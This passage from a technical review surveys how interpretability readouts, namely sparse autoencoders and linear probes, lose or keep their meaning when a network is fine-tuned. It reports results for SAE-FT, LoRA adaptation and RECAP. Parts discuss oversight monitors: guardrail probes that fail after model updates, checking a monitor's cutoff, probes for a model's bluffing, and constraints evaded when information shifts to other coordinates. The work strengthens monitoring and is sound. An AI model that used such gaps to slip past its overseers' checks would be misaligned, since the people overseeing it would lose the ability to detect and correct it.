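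| Model | ImageNet | Average of four altered versions | Variance the SAE leaves unexplained | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3% | 59.5% | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 64.4% | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| L2 | 82.8% | 64.5% | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% | 0.25 | 0.78 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the old SAE did worse than always predicting the average activation, which would leave all of the variance unexplained (a fraction of 1.00). SAEs transferred far better between most base and chat language models, so that result doesn't hold for every kind of fine-tuning.

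Either penalty prevented this collapse. SAE-FT beat L2 by 0.1 points in accuracy and robustness, about as much as results varied between runs, and Morelli and colleagues call the gains marginal. The difference in accuracy was clearest on wildlife photographs, which the original CLIP handles badly. On those from a shifted distribution, SAE-FT reached an F1 score of 38.1 and L2 reached 34.7.

SAE-FT mainly adds control over the latents. Overlap rose from 0.67 to 0.78, but reconstruction became slightly worse. The activations also became more concentrated on a few latents, as expected if the encoder was reweighting old features. In one photograph of a pirate ship, the "schooner" latent was originally stronger than the "pirate ship" latent, and fine-tuning reversed their order while keeping both active.

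SAE-FT preserves which features are active on an image but not their strengths, so someone who takes the strongest latent as the image's main content may get a different answer after fine-tuning. The overlap score is also not independent evidence, because the loss trains the encoder to keep it high as measured by this SAE. Measuring overlap with a second SAE, trained separately on the original model, would be a fairer test. The method is also sensitive to the choice of SAE. Keeping 32 latents instead of 16, without retuning the penalties, lowered accuracy on one altered version of ImageNet from 78.5% to 72.0%.

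Morelli and colleagues ran one test with a frozen readout, using CLIP's original text encoder to classify four other image collections with the models fine-tuned on ImageNet. Average accuracy was 86.7% for the original model, 83.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 87.8% with either SAE-FT or L2, so the directions for class names stayed accurate under both methods. The researchers did not collect new descriptions of the latents after fine-tuning, so the only evidence that the old descriptions still fit is a set of selected examples.

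### Adapting the network to a frozen dictionary

A developer can make a model depend on its SAE by passing the SAE's reconstruction to later layers in place of the original activations. Those layers then receive information about earlier computation only through the latents, so the model passes the dependence test by construction. But the reconstruction is imperfect, so the model predicts text less well.

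In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) adapted the model to the SAE to reduce the loss added by inserting it. They kept the SAE frozen and trained small added weights (LoRA) to bring the model's output probabilities back to those of the original model. Across Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, this removed 30% to 55% of the added loss, using only 15 million tokens of text. The adapted models' loss was still 0.01 to 0.17 above the original. At 0.17, the model typically gives the correct next token about 16% less probability than the original model does. Adapting only the layer directly after the SAE gave 88% of the benefit of adapting all later layers.

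Whether the latents can change depends on where the added weights go. With the public Gemma Scope SAEs, Chen and colleagues adapted only the layers after the SAE. The earlier layers stayed the same, so every latent kept exactly the same activation on the same text. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which trains a language model to describe SAE latents in words, also freezes all the layers up to the point where it inserts a latent's direction. This is the simplest way to guarantee stability, although a model that has learned to write different text will also have different inputs, because the text it generates becomes part of its input.

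For SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents, Chen and colleagues could adapt all the layers, including the earlier ones. Adapting the earlier layers removes the guarantee. It also encourages leakage, because these layers can lower the training loss by passing useful information through the exact values of the latents, whether or not that information fits the latents' labels.

They tested more than performance in this riskier setting, but they did not compare each latent's meaning before and after. A language model rated the latents about equally interpretable (0.832 before and 0.830 after), but a latent could switch from representing apologies to representing recipes without lowering this score. Probes that use only the best latent for a property became more accurate, rising from 0.732 to 0.760, but choosing the best latent again is a form of refitting.

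Their steering experiment came closest to testing the old labels. They chose four latents, for machine learning, San Francisco, Donald Trump and Covid-19, and strengthened each one while the model processed text on its topic. This raised the likelihood of that text slightly more in the adapted model than in the original, by 0.4 to 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, with little extra effect on unrelated text. These four latents passed the intervention test, but they are a tiny sample of the 18,432 in the dictionary.

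The dependence also lasts only while the SAE stays in place. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the smallest adapted model scored 45.8% with the SAE inserted and 50.0% without it, so a developer has a reason to remove it. Chen and colleagues trained the model only to imitate its original outputs, and nobody has shown whether the latents would keep their meaning if it had to learn a new task through them.

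### Refitting after each training stage

A developer can also let the network change and refit the readout after each stage. This works when the information is still in the layer. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's reinforcement-learning run, refitting recovered about half of the lost accuracy. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found a more extreme case in small models, where old probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. A label-free repair like Duan's restored the probes in all nine cases. A rotation alone reversed only about half of the drop, so the activations had also stretched or mixed along some directions.

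Such repairs don't always work as well. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that, in two language models, label-free repair sometimes stopped improving before it matched a refitted probe, or did worse than the frozen probe. A developer therefore needs some labelled examples to check the repair, even if fitting it requires none.

When refitting a probe that measures a property of the text, the developer can reuse the original labelled examples. If the probe measures the model's own behaviour, such as bluffing, the old labels may be wrong for the new model, and the developer has to collect new ones.

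Validating a monitor can take more examples than fitting it. Suppose the monitor's cutoff is meant to flag 1% of harmless requests. If the developer tests it on 100 harmless requests and it flags none, the true rate could still be 3%, since a monitor with that rate would flag none about 5% of the time. With 3,000 requests, the standard error of the measured rate is about 0.2 percentage points. The developer has to repeat this check after every update because the old cutoff may no longer give a 1% rate.

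Refitting an SAE means training a new dictionary. For CLIP, this took Morelli and colleagues about 70 minutes on one GPU, including storing the activations. For a 2-billion-parameter language model, Chen and colleagues needed 59 hours to reach one of their target losses. The new latents then need new labels, and they may not correspond to the old ones.

A refitted readout also can't show that an earlier constraint held. Suppose a developer penalises the coordinate $h_1$, labelled "striped", to stop a network from using stripes in its answers. During training, the information about stripes moves to $h_2$. The penalty stays at zero and a refitted probe detects stripes perfectly by reading $h_2$, even though the penalty no longer restricts the use of stripes. The old probe would reveal the problem, because it would find no stripes in photographs full of them. The constraint was defined with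 the old probe, so the developer needs to keep it and report the results from both probes.

A refitted probe does not show what the output depends on either. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* also cites a study of compressed models in which the fact that a probe still detected harmful requests did not guarantee that the model still refused them.

Another option is to keep training the readout along with the network, as Guide Labs did with Steerling-8B's concept labels. Dingeto's version, RECAP, adds linear classifiers that predict chosen content from a hidden layer and includes their error in the training loss. In a language model with 160 million parameters, new probes could detect 64 chosen words with an AUC of 0.95 or higher, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. With a balanced loss, text prediction worsened by about 0.01, which was too small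 to distinguish from zero.

A fresh probe is the right check here, because the network and the built-in classifiers could adapt to each other. When Dingeto increased the number of words to 512, the built-in classifiers reached a low loss by always predicting that a word was absent, and only the independent probe revealed this. Giving rare words more weight fixed the problem, but the performance penalty rose to between 0.14 and 0.20. RECAP keeps the chosen content readable, but the direction that encodes it can still move during training.

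The table compares these methods with the earlier ones that also tried to preserve readings.

| Method | What it protects | Measured result | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting paths into frozen neurons | The frozen neurons' function after the cut | Old-task accuracy of 57%, against 6% without the cut | The cut itself changes features, and residual streams stay open |
| Drift-value | Weights whose updates would disturb outputs most | Old-task accuracy of 50%, against 26% with nothing frozen | Inputs still change, and nobody tested feature labels |
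| LDIFS | Activations on the new task's images | Refitted probes gained 0.9 points on other tasks, against a loss of 2.6 | No test with a frozen readout |
| SAE-FT | The set of active latents on each image | Feature overlap of 0.78, against 0.67 for L2 | Strengths can change, and nobody relabelled the latents |
| Concept rehearsal | Concept probabilities on stored examples | 86% of concepts right with 1% labels, against 19% for replay alone | Preserves wrong concepts too |
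| ICICLE's penalty | Similarity scores near old prototypes' best matches | Region overlap of 0.73, against 0.15 | The strength of responses still changes |
| Steerling-8B's continued supervision | Agreement with concept labels | Alignment of 3.77 before instruction tuning and 3.81 after | No comparison without the concept losses |
| RECAP | Linear readability of chosen content | Fresh-probe AUC of at least 0.95, against 0.77–0.80 | The direction can move, and the output may not use it |
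| Adapting the model around an SAE | The SAE, and its readings if only later layers change | 30–55% of the added loss removed | Old labels tested by steering four latents, with no new task |
| Refitting the readout | Nothing inside the network | Accuracy of 0.79, against 0.71 for the frozen probe | Cannot show that an old constraint held |
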